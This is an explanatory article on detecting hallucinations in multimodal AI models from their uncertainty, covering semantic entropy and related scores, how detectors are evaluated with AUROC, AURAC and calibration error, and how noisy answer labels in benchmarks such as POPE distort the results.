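# Detecting hallucinations in large multimodal models from model uncertainty: how detectors are tested with AUROC, AURAC and expected calibration error

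## Uncertainty as a detector of wrong answers

A large multimodal model (LMM) is an AI model that takes in images, video, audio or other data along with text, and usually answers in text. For example, a user can give it a chest X-ray and ask for a diagnosis. Papers also use the term MLLM, or LVLM and VLM for models that handle images and text. Some of the answers are wrong but read much like correct ones. Uncertainty-based detection tries to find these by measuring the model's uncertainty about each answer and treating the most uncertain ones as suspect.

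Such a wrong answer is usually called a hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality errors, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the input. Naming the wrong architect for a building in a photo is a factuality error. Describing a dog that isn't in the photo is a faithfulness error, and Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) use this sort of case to introduce the problem in *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*. Detection experiments mostly count any answer that doesn't match a reference answer as a hallucination, whichever type of error it is. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) accept this for multiple-choice and short answers. They prefer the term "error detection" for longer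 answers, which can fail by leaving something out or being too cautious, without inventing anything.

The wording of an answer reveals very little about whether it is correct. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other frontier models of late 2025 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described the missing image in confident detail more than 60% of the time. With the extra prompt instructions that are common in model evaluations, most of them did so 90 to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination, because the model invents an entire input rather than adding false details to a real one. In both cases, though, nothing in the text shows the reader that it is unreliable.

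A user who asks a model a question does not have the right answer to check the response against. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) gives the example of breaking news, where no reference exists yet and a second "teacher" model used to grade the answer may be just as out of date. Other automatic checks compare the answer with a list of objects known to be in the picture, but one of them, CHAIR, covers only 80 classes of object. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) write in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* that human review of every answer does not scale to routine clinical work in radiology. These limits explain the interest in a score that comes from the model's own behaviour and needs no reference. A system can use such a score to decide when to refuse to answer, run a further check, or pass the question to a person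 or a stronger model.

### Why ask the same question again

The simplest approach is to ask the model how sure it is. Zhang and colleagues tried this and found that the models were severely overconfident, giving high confidence to hallucinated answers even when the prompt raised the possibility of hallucination. The probability a model assigns to its answer is more useful, where it is available, but mainly on questions like those in the model's training data. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested this probability on BLIP, an older vision-language model. On such questions, BLIP was almost perfect once they had rejected the least confident 40% of its answers. On adversarial questions and questions that needed outside knowledge, it was still wrong about 40% of the time after they had rejected half of its answers.

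The alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answer changes. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. If the image and the training data point clearly to one answer, that answer gets most of the probability and repeated draws agree. Otherwise, the probability is spread over several plausible answers and the draws differ.

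Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, illustrate this by asking a text model for the target of the drug Sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call the wrong answer a confabulation, meaning a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random draws). A blog post of the same title by OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, suggests asking again with a different seed to see whether the answer changes.

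The mirage experiments are a good example of how uncertainty can reveal wrong answers, although Asadi and colleagues did not set out to build a detector. They asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from a nonexistent image in five medical fields, repeating each question 200 times and changing only the seed. Some replies reported a normal finding, and others gave no diagnosis or noted that the image was missing. The rest named a range of diseases, with heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma among the most common. Because these diagnoses varied so much, a user who saw twenty of them would have reason to doubt them, but a user who saw only one would not.

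A second way to ask a model about an image again is to change the input slightly while keeping its meaning, which is called a perturbation. Khan and Fu start from the observation that a person should give the same answer to a question asked in two wordings. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to the image by blurring it and checking whether the model's answer stays the same. They reason that a nearsighted person who identifies an object the same way with and without glasses is probably sure of it.

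This reasoning does not apply to errors that the model repeats. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data, or that has a systematic fault in its reasoning, will give the same wrong answer on every draw. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their method to confabulations, so its usefulness depends on what share of errors are confabulations. Their evidence that the share is large is indirect. Their score predicted errors of all kinds better than a classifier trained on the model's internal state, even though the classifier could in principle have caught the repeated errors too. That is suggestive, but the classifier may have been weak, and the comparison used text models from 2023.

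### The test in five steps

To test such a detector, researchers need to control how random the model's answers are, using a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw score for each possible next token. Dividing these scores by the temperature *T* before turning them into probabilities has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that they add up to 1.

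Suppose a model is shown a slice from a brain scan and asked which plane the slice lies in. At *T* = 1 it gives "axial" a probability of 0.6, "coronal" 0.3 and "sagittal" 0.1. Lowering the temperature to *T* = 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to sum to 1, so "axial" gets 0.999, "coronal" 0.001 and "sagittal" almost 0. Sampling at the low temperature therefore returns the most probable answer almost every time, while samples at the high temperature show how strongly the model favours that answer.

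The test below follows the design of Wienholt and colleagues, who ran it on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 706 radiology image-question pairs. Only the brain scan and its answers are invented.

1. Generate the answer. The model answers once, at temperature 0.1. This stands for the answer a user would see, and it is the one that counts for accuracy. Here it is "axial".
2. Label the answer. A grader compares it with the reference, which is "coronal", and marks it wrong. Wienholt and colleagues used an automatic check by a GPT model and then a manual review, with radiologists deciding the doubtful cases.
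3. Compute the uncertainty score without looking at the reference. The model answers the same question 15 more times at temperature 1. Suppose it gives "axial" nine times, "coronal" four times and "sagittal" twice. The entropy of these answers, a measure of how widely they are spread, is 0.40 on a scale that runs from 0, when all 15 agree, to about 1.18, when all 15 differ. Answers that mean the same thing count as one, so "an axial slice" goes with "axial".
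4. Repeat this over a whole dataset. Every question yields a score and a label.
5. Compare the scores with the labels. By the convention that Seifi and colleagues also follow, the positive class (what the detector is looking for) is a wrong answer, and a higher score means more uncertainty. A good score is high on the wrong answers and low on the right ones.

Only step 2 uses the reference. Researchers need it to test whether the score works, but a hospital using the detector would run only steps 1 and 3, then accept or reject the answer according to a threshold. Wienholt and colleagues tried two thresholds, 0.3 and 0.6. The detector would reject the wrong answer "axial" at 0.3 but accept it at the looser threshold of 0.6.

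GPT-4o answered 51.7% of all the questions correctly, and 76.3% of the 334 questions that scored 0.3 or less. That is a large gain, but it required refusing more than half of the questions, and most of it comes from the kinds of question that the filter removed. GPT-4o was very poor at naming abnormalities (13.6% correct on one of the two datasets), and the filter removed 114 of those 125 questions. By a rough calculation from the published counts, keeping the same number of questions of each type but picking them at random within the type would have raised accuracy to about 69%. Only the remaining seven points or so come from telling right answers from wrong ones among similar questions.

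A score that finds the hard types of question without being told which they are is still useful. But a radiologist who already knows that GPT-4o cannot name abnormalities can flag those questions without generating 15 extra samples.

### Three questions to ask of a score

Accuracy at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at others, so researchers summarise step 5 with metrics calculated from the whole set of scores. Three are common, and each measures something different.

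- Do wrong answers rank above right ones? The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.
- Does accuracy rise when the system rejects its uncertain answers? The area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC) is the accuracy on the answers kept, averaged over all shares of answers kept, when the most uncertain go first.
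- Does a score of 0.3 mean a 30% chance of error? Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the error rate that the scores predict and the error rate that occurs, over groups of answers with similar scores.

A score can do well on one of these metrics and badly on another. Halving every score in a dataset leaves AUROC and AURAC unchanged, because the order of the answers stays the same, but it can change the calibration error a great deal. The entropy of 0.40 in the brain-scan example is not a probability, so calibration error can be measured only after converting it into one. Farquhar and colleagues point out that AURAC depends more than AUROC does on how accurate the model was to begin with.

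### From text models to five kinds of input

The approach began with text. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which is the entropy of several sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. They grouped the answers because entropy computed over the exact words would count variation between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as uncertainty, even though the two sentences mean the same thing.

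Farquhar and colleagues extended the method to sentence-length and paragraph-length answers in *Nature* in June 2024. They also introduced AURAC and a "discrete" version of semantic entropy, which counts answers and so works on commercial models that don't provide probabilities. Wienholt and colleagues later used this version. Over 30 combinations of task and text model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

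VL-Uncertainty applied the idea to images in November 2024. Zhang and colleagues blurred each picture to five degrees, had a small language model rephrase the question five times, and computed the entropy of the five resulting answers. Their claim that this is the first uncertainty-based framework for detecting hallucinations in vision-language models is slightly overstated. In April of that year, Khan and Fu had used consistency over rephrased questions to find unreliable answers, and in August Li and colleagues had compared several uncertainty-based and consistency-based detectors on such models. VL-Uncertainty added the perturbation of picture and question together. Its main results give only the share of correct verdicts at a single fixed threshold, so they don't show how well the score ranks answers in general.

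The successor, *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025), filled that gap. It covers text, images, video, audio and point clouds (sets of points in space that describe a solid shape), uses ten models and 18 benchmarks, and reports AUROC, AURAC and ECE side by side.

The newest broad comparison, by Seifi and colleagues (September 2026), covers twelve openly available models and five benchmarks of questions about images. The best single method averaged an AUROC of 0.74. Even if a user accepts errors in a fifth of the answers given, the best methods let the models answer far fewer questions than a perfect ranking would. Seifi and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is ready for safe deployment.

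## Labelling the answers as right or hallucinated

The best average AUROC that Seifi and colleagues measured for a single method was 0.74. AUROC measures how well a set of scores agrees with a set of labels, so it will be inaccurate if some of the labels are wrong. The same is true of AURAC and the calibration error, because they are also calculated as if every label were correct. For example, if the grader marks a right answer wrong, a method that correctly gives that answer low uncertainty will be rated worse for it.

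Papers on uncertainty call the grading rule a correctness function. It takes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns right or wrong.

### Ways to grade an answer

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, because the grader only has to check whether the model picked the reference option. But a model can pick that option by luck, and the label doesn't show when that happened.

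Free-form answers are harder to label. Researchers have traditionally counted the words an answer shares with the reference. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for grading summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Dividing its length by the number of words in the reference gives the recall, and dividing it by the number of words in the answer gives the precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Researchers then choose a cut-off and count every answer with a higher F1 score as right.

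Suppose the reference is "black cat". The answer "The animal on the sofa is a black cat" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/9, so its F1 is 0.36. The wrong answer "black dog" has a recall and precision of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.50. Because the wrong answer scores higher, no cut-off can label only the correct answer as right. With a cut-off of 0.3 both answers are labelled right, and with a cut-off of 0.4 only the wrong one is.

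The correct answer scored low because it was long. If an answer of *L* words contains all *r* words of the reference in order, its F1 is 2*r*/(*r* + *L*), which falls as the answer grows. SQuAD F1, a similar measure that ignores word order, has the same weakness. Recall alone avoids it, but would also accept "a black cat or a black dog". Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off either. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists values from 0.1 to 1.0 in earlier tests of uncertainty scores.

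Embedding measures such as BERTScore and SentenceBERT use a neural network to turn each text into lists of numbers, then compare them. This helps with synonyms but still requires a cut-off. An LLM judge avoids the cut-off by reading the question, reference and answer and returning a verdict. AlignScore uses a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree, but it returns a number instead of a verdict.

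Researchers check all of these methods against human graders. Santilli and colleagues told their graders to ignore their own knowledge and to accept paraphrases and any extra detail that didn't contradict the reference. So even human labels are based on whether an answer agrees with the reference, and they will be wrong wherever the reference is wrong.

### How labels change the ranking of methods

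Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels matters. They had four text models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) answer questions from four datasets, each in one brief sentence, and evaluated eight uncertainty methods on the answers. They labelled the answers with seven correctness functions, ranging from ROUGE to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model used as a judge. Changing only the labels changed which uncertainty methods performed best.

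Four people graded each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B as a check on which labels to trust. The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human graders, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1.0, which accepts an answer only if it contains the whole reference. These three also produced fairly stable rankings of the uncertainty methods. Most of the commonly used overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly with the human graders, and some gave nearly every answer the same label when the cut-off was badly chosen.

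Answer length, used as the uncertainty score, did about as well as real methods under the overlap and embedding labels but came last under the LLM judge and AlignScore.

Santilli and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of labelling error. If the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, they only blur the line between right and wrong answers. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their derivation then simplifies to:

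measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1)

Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough answers the methods keep the same ranking, as long as *a* + *b* is more than 1. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar formula for labels that flip at random with probability *p*, where the factor is 1 − 2*p*. Flipping 10% of labels would lower an AUROC from 0.80 to 0.74.

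That figure assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, flipping the same 10% of labels leaves about twice as many right answers as real errors in the "wrong" group, and the AUROC drops to 0.59. The same rate of label noise therefore lowers the AUROC more as models become more accurate.

Grading errors that share a cause with the detector's score can change the ranking. The invented example below has eight answers to questions with two-word reference answers. The right answers contain the reference, the wrong ones share no words with it, and the grader uses ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.3.

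| Truth | Words in answer | Entropy | ROUGE-L F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | right |
| right | 6 | 0.5 | 0.50 | right |
| right | 20 | 0.1 | 0.18 | wrong |
| right | 25 | 0.3 | 0.15 | wrong |
| wrong | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | wrong |
| wrong | 8 | 0.7 | 0 | wrong |
| wrong | 18 | 0.8 | 0 | wrong |
| wrong | 22 | 0.9 | 0 | wrong |

With the true labels, entropy ranks the wrong answer above the right one in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.94. Length does so in only 8 (0.50), which is no better than chance. With the ROUGE labels, entropy orders 8 of 12 pairs correctly (0.67) and length orders 11 (0.92), so length wrongly appears to be the much better detector. If the grader had instead mislabelled two right answers picked at random, entropy would have averaged 0.79 and length 0.50, so entropy would still have ranked first.

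Answer length can easily cause this problem because many uncertainty scores depend on it. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so longer answers tend to look less certain. Santilli and colleagues expect other shared causes too. Rare words, for example, might raise the model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with the reference.

### Detectors re-scored with better labels

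*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much published results can depend on ROUGE. It re-evaluated detectors for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, replacing ROUGE-L labels with labels from GPT-4o mini. For Mistral on a set of Google search questions, the AUROC of perplexity (a score computed from the average log-probability of the tokens) fell from 0.852 to 0.584.

The ranking also changed. Under ROUGE labels, EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal representations vary between samples, averaged 0.817 on Mistral over three datasets, compared with 0.782 for semantic entropy. Under the judge's labels, EigenScore averaged 0.656 and semantic entropy 0.712. Semantic entropy was less sensitive to the labels than most methods, and its average on Llama hardly changed.

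A further experiment repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing their content. With four repeats, the AUROC on the search questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers. They confirmed 74% of the errors the judge had flagged, but only 40% of those ROUGE had flagged. The sample was chosen to include cases where the two methods disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers.

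However, wrong answers sometimes do tend to be longer. When the prompts included five example answers, average answer length had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral even under the judge's labels, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. A new method should therefore have to outperform answer length before anyone credits it with measuring more than length.

Researchers can also make a favoured method look better, even unintentionally, by their choice of labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the correctness function that helped each method most. Perplexity finished in the top three 12.5% of the time under an average of several LLM judges, and 44.4% of the time under its most favourable labels.

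They suggest computing the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, and averaging over four judges roughly halved it. A 0.02 lead in AUROC measured with a single judge is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Judges on multimodal answers

The experiments above used text models, but several papers from 2026 test judges on multimodal tasks. A judge that has a reference answer doesn't need to see the image. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades free-form answers about images with Qwen2.5-14B, a text model that is given only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. In *HALP* (2026), a GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three human experts on 97% of 200 examples.

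Other tasks leave more room for interpretation, so the choice of judge matters a great deal. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) compared three judges with human hallucination labels on 100 answers about remote-sensing images, such as satellite photos. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human label 95% of the time, Qwen3-max 75% and Gemini-3-pro 67%. The paper points to borderline cases, such as weak evidence and ambiguous regions of the image, as a source of disagreement. If the judges made errors at random and half the answers were right, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure 0.77 with GPT-5.2's labels and 0.60 with Gemini-3-pro's.

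Labelling is even harder without a reference answer, because the judge has to do the same visual task as the model under test and may make the same mistakes. *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini directly whether a verb described an image, and both tended to accept more answers than people did.

Agreement between the judge and human graders was also modest in *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), which covers models that produce several kinds of output. Scott's pi, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 on 1,499 outputs. Chance agreement was near 50%, so the judge and graders must have agreed about 70% of the time.

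Human annotators also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match their labels. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims they both labelled. On larger samples, three LLM judges agreed with the first annotator on 90 to 95% of claims and with the second on 80 to 90%. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.2 judged overstated claims more strictly than the second annotator did.

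### Errors that are not hallucinations

Seifi and colleagues had GPT-4o label every answer at temperature 0. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returned Yes if the two answers matched in meaning, allowing synonyms and paraphrases, or No if they didn't. For multiple-choice questions, it matched the option number. They used the same judge and prompt for every model and method, and dropped any item on which the judge call failed. Because the labels record whether an answer matches the reference, even a perfectly applied label may not show whether the answer was hallucinated.

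A "No" is harder to interpret when the answer is a paragraph than when it is one word, because a wrong one-word answer has usually just named the wrong thing. Suppose the reference describes a cat asleep on a sofa beside a lamp. One model leaves out the lamp, another replies that the picture is too dark to describe, and a third gets everything right but adds a dog. A judge may mark all three wrong, though only the third model invented anything. The labels that Seifi and colleagues used do not separate these cases, which is why they use the term "error detection".

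Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has about a 60% chance of being entirely right. Grading each claim separately, as *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* does, shows which part is wrong. Each claim then also needs its own uncertainty score.

Papers also differ on whether a refusal, such as "I don't know", counts as an error. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) asked text models about things that do not exist and counted an admission of ignorance as the right answer. Each rule makes sense for its own dataset.

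Hajji and colleagues also show that an answer can be true and still contradict the input. If a passage states that Google was founded in 2001, a model that answers 1998 is correct but contradicts the passage. In their experiments, semantic entropy worked well for detecting errors from gaps in the model's knowledge but generally failed to detect conflicts with the input. Labelling both kinds of error simply as "wrong" would hide that difference, which is a concern for image questions because their answers can fail in either way.

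### Checking for objects with CHAIR and POPE

Object-level tests use a narrower definition of hallucination: the model mentions an object that is not in the picture. CHAIR, introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), compares the objects named in a caption with human annotations of the image. It has two versions:

- CHAIR<sub>i</sub> = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
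- CHAIR<sub>s</sub> = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

A caption that names a cat, a sofa and a nonexistent dog has a CHAIR<sub>i</sub> of 1/3 and counts as one hallucinated caption. Omitting a lamp that is in the image doesn't change the score. CHAIR therefore isolates invented objects better than a judge's verdict does, but it ignores wrong colours, counts and positions. *MetaToken* (2024) uses CHAIR to label each object in a caption as real or hallucinated, so that a detector can score objects one by one.

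CHAIR also depends heavily on caption length. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models for "a short caption" of an image and then for "a brief description". With the second wording, mPLUG-Owl's captions grew from 36 to 99 words on average, and the share containing a hallucinated object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%.

Li, Du and colleagues proposed POPE to avoid this. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The other half are about absent objects, chosen at random, because they are common in the dataset, or because they often appear alongside the objects in the picture. A false "yes" is a hallucination and a false "no" is an oversight, so no judge is needed to tell them apart.

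POPE's labels come from an older image dataset, MSCOCO, and some are wrong or ambiguous. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated all 500 images. Among questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Among the "no" questions, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. In one error, a picture labelled as containing a motorcycle showed a scooter.

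These numbers are large compared with current models' error rates. Outright mistakes affect about 5.5% of all POPE questions, while the models that Neuhaus and Hein tested scored around 88% on average, so bad labels could account for almost half of the apparent errors. After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models by F1 score. These mistakes distort a detector's evaluation more than random noise would, because a model that is sure, and right, that the scooter is not a motorcycle is counted as making a confident error.

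*DASH* (2025) also found a lot of label noise among the remaining false "yes" answers, and concluded that POPE is saturated. Researchers still use POPE and CHAIR. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) reported results on both for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models from 2023.

### A procedure for labelling

These findings suggest the following way to label answers for a test of a detector.

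1. Choose a grading method that suits the answers. Match the options for multiple-choice questions, and use an LLM judge with a reference for free-form ones. Write down in advance how it should treat refusals, omissions and partly right answers.
2. Check the judge against people on a sample from the same dataset and models. With 200 answers and 95% agreement, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Have at least two people grade each answer, to show how often humans disagree.
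3. Look at which answers the judge mislabels. Among the answers that people marked right, those that the judge got wrong should have about the same length and uncertainty as the rest, and likewise among those that people marked wrong. If they differ, the labels may favour some methods even when overall agreement is high.
4. Keep the judge separate from any model that helps compute the score. Santilli and colleagues warn that if one model does both jobs, its mistakes can affect the label and the score together and inflate the result. This applies to P(true) and also to the model that groups sampled answers by meaning. Seifi and colleagues used GPT-4o for the labels and Qwen2.5-7B for the grouping.
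5. Report base accuracy for each dataset. In the experiments by Seifi and colleagues, it ranged from 45.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, to 84.9% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Without it, a reader cannot tell how many errors the detector had to find, or how far a given amount of label noise could have moved the result.

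## Computing the uncertainty score

Once the answers have labels, researchers compute an uncertainty score for each one. Seifi and colleagues sort the methods into three families, based on whether the score comes from the model's statements about its own answer, the probabilities it assigns to tokens, or the variation in meaning between repeated answers. These families need different kinds of access to the model. A commercial model may return only text, while users of an openly available one can also see its token probabilities and internal states.

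The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Seifi and colleagues measure this in forward passes, their term for complete runs of the multimodal model on a question. Generating the answer takes one pass, so a method that needs 10 more samples requires 11.

### Asking the model

Seifi and colleagues ask the model to state a confidence between 0 and 100% along with its answer, in a fixed format. The uncertainty score is one minus the confidence, so an answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.2. A reply that does not follow the format scores 1. Such replies made up 9.6% of the total, and 25.9% for the worst model. Of the replies that did follow the format, 80.7% gave the highest possible confidence. Most answers therefore have the same score, and no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones among them.

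Abstention is simpler. The model is prompted to return "unknown" if it cannot answer confidently, and the score is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Seifi and colleagues count any reply containing "unknown" as an abstention, so "the painter is unknown" would score 1 even when it is the correct answer.

Both methods work on any model that returns text, and they add no passes because the statement comes with the answer. However, the extra instruction can change the answer. A system can avoid this by asking for the answer with the normal prompt and running the abstention prompt separately, but this requires a second pass.

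P(true) also asks the model about its answer, but reads a probability instead of a written number. The model first answers as usual. A second prompt then shows it the question and that answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. Seifi and colleagues add up the probability of every way of writing each option, such as "A", "(A" and "True", and compute:

P(true) = *m*<sub>A</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>)

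Here *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> are the total probabilities for the two options, and the uncertainty score is 1 − P(true). If the "true" forms have a total probability of 0.45 and the "false" forms 0.15, with the rest on unrelated tokens, P(true) is 0.75 and the score is 0.25.

This calculation needs the raw probabilities. Models usually generate text with filters that remove unlikely tokens, and a filter can remove one of the two options. Seifi and colleagues turned the filters off for this pass because otherwise P(true) would often have been exactly 0.5 or 1.

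### Reading the token probabilities

The second family uses the probabilities the model computes while writing. At each position *l* in the answer, the model has a distribution over its whole vocabulary. Two numbers describe how uncertain that step was:

- Entropy: *H*<sub>l</sub> = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary
- Negative log-likelihood (NLL): NLL<sub>l</sub> = −log *p*(*y*<sub>l</sub>), where *y*<sub>l</sub> is the token the model actually wrote

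All logarithms in this section are natural. In the earlier brain scan example, the model gives "axial" a probability of 0.6, "coronal" 0.3 and "sagittal" 0.1. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are, so it is 0.90 whichever word the model writes. NLL measures how unlikely the written word was, so it is 0.51 for "axial" but 2.30 for "sagittal".

An answer with several tokens has one entropy per token, and researchers take either the mean or the maximum. Suppose the model writes "The plane is axial" and the entropies of the four tokens are 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.90. The mean is 0.245 and the maximum is 0.90. If the model adds ten filler tokens with an entropy of 0.02 each, it is no surer about the plane, but the mean drops to 0.08 while the maximum stays at 0.90.

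The maximum has a different weakness in long answers. A model may give similar probabilities to starting with "The scan" and "This image", and that harmless choice can produce the highest entropy in the whole answer. Seifi and colleagues similarly explain that token-level scores do badly on long answers because the correctness of such an answer depends much less on any single token.

These scores need token probabilities, so they don't work on models that return only text. They need no extra model runs if the system reads the probabilities while the model generates its answer. However, the low temperature used for that answer causes a problem, explained below in the part on temperature.

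### Semantic entropy from five samples

To compute semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues first group the sampled answers into clusters by two-way entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other. "A golden retriever" entails "a dog", but not the reverse, so these two answers go into separate clusters.

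If *p*(*C*<sub>k</sub>) is the probability of cluster *k*, the score is:

SE = −Σ *p*(*C*<sub>k</sub>) log *p*(*C*<sub>k</sub>)

Kuhn and colleagues get *p*(*C*<sub>k</sub>) by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in the cluster. Seifi and colleagues do the same after adjusting each probability for answer length. The discrete version uses the share of samples in each cluster instead.

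Suppose the model answers the brain-scan question five more times and gives "axial" three times, "coronal" once and "sagittal" once. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.950

The maximum score with five samples is ln 5 = 1.609, which occurs when every answer is different. Dividing the score by this maximum gives 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of a score depends on the base of the logarithm and the number of samples, so a threshold chosen for one set-up doesn't carry over to another. The 0.40 in the earlier example used 15 samples and base-10 logarithms, and would be 0.93 with natural logarithms.

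The clusters formed from five answers can have only seven combinations of sizes, so the score can take only seven values. The last column gives the chance of each combination if the model's true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Cluster sizes | Entropy | Divided by ln 5 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| 4, 1 | 0.500 | 0.31 | 29% |
| 3, 2 | 0.673 | 0.42 | 32% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.950 | 0.59 | 17% |
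| 2, 2, 1 | 1.055 | 0.66 | 15% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.332 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.609 | 1 | 0% |

With only seven possible values, a dataset of a thousand questions will contain many ties. Ten samples allow 39 values, but this helps only if the answers vary. In the experiments by Seifi and colleagues, ten answers to a multiple-choice question fell into an average of 1.4 clusters on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, so a large share of those questions must have scored exactly 0. Weighting the clusters by the model's probabilities breaks some ties, but not those at 0, because a single cluster has an entropy of 0 whatever its weight.

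The table also shows how noisy a score from five samples is. The same model, equally uncertain about the same scan, could score 0 on one attempt and 1.055 on the next. The scores are also too low on average, mainly because rare answers often don't turn up in five draws. The average over the table is 0.67, while the entropy of the true probabilities is 0.90.

### Grading similarity instead of clustering

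Clustering treats each pair of answers as the same or different. Suppose the model answers a question about an animal with "a dog" three times, "a golden retriever" once and "a cat" once. The clusters have sizes 3, 1 and 1, so the entropy is 0.950. If the model had answered "a horse" instead of "a golden retriever", the entropy would be the same, even though the answers would disagree more.

*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) replaces the clusters with a table of similarities between answers, called a semantic kernel. The score is the von Neumann entropy of this table, a quantity that physicists use to measure how mixed a quantum state is. If *K* is the kernel, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on are its eigenvalues, the score is:

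KLE = −Σ λ<sub>i</sub> log λ<sub>i</sub>

This is the ordinary entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of cluster probabilities. Semantic entropy is the special case in which every similarity is either 0 or 1. For example, if five answers fall into clusters of 3, 1 and 1, the table has 1/5 for every pair in the same cluster and 0 for every other pair. Its eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, so its entropy is 0.950, the same as before.

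Seifi and colleagues build the graded version as follows.

1. For each pair of answers, count how many of the two directions of entailment hold. "A dog" and "a dog" get 2, "a golden retriever" and "a dog" get 1, and "a cat" and "a dog" get 0.
2. Treat these counts as the strengths of links in a network of answers.
3. Turn the network into a kernel by a calculation that works like heat spreading along the links for a fixed time, which they set to 0.3. Answers that share a lot of heat count as similar.
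4. Scale the kernel and compute its entropy.

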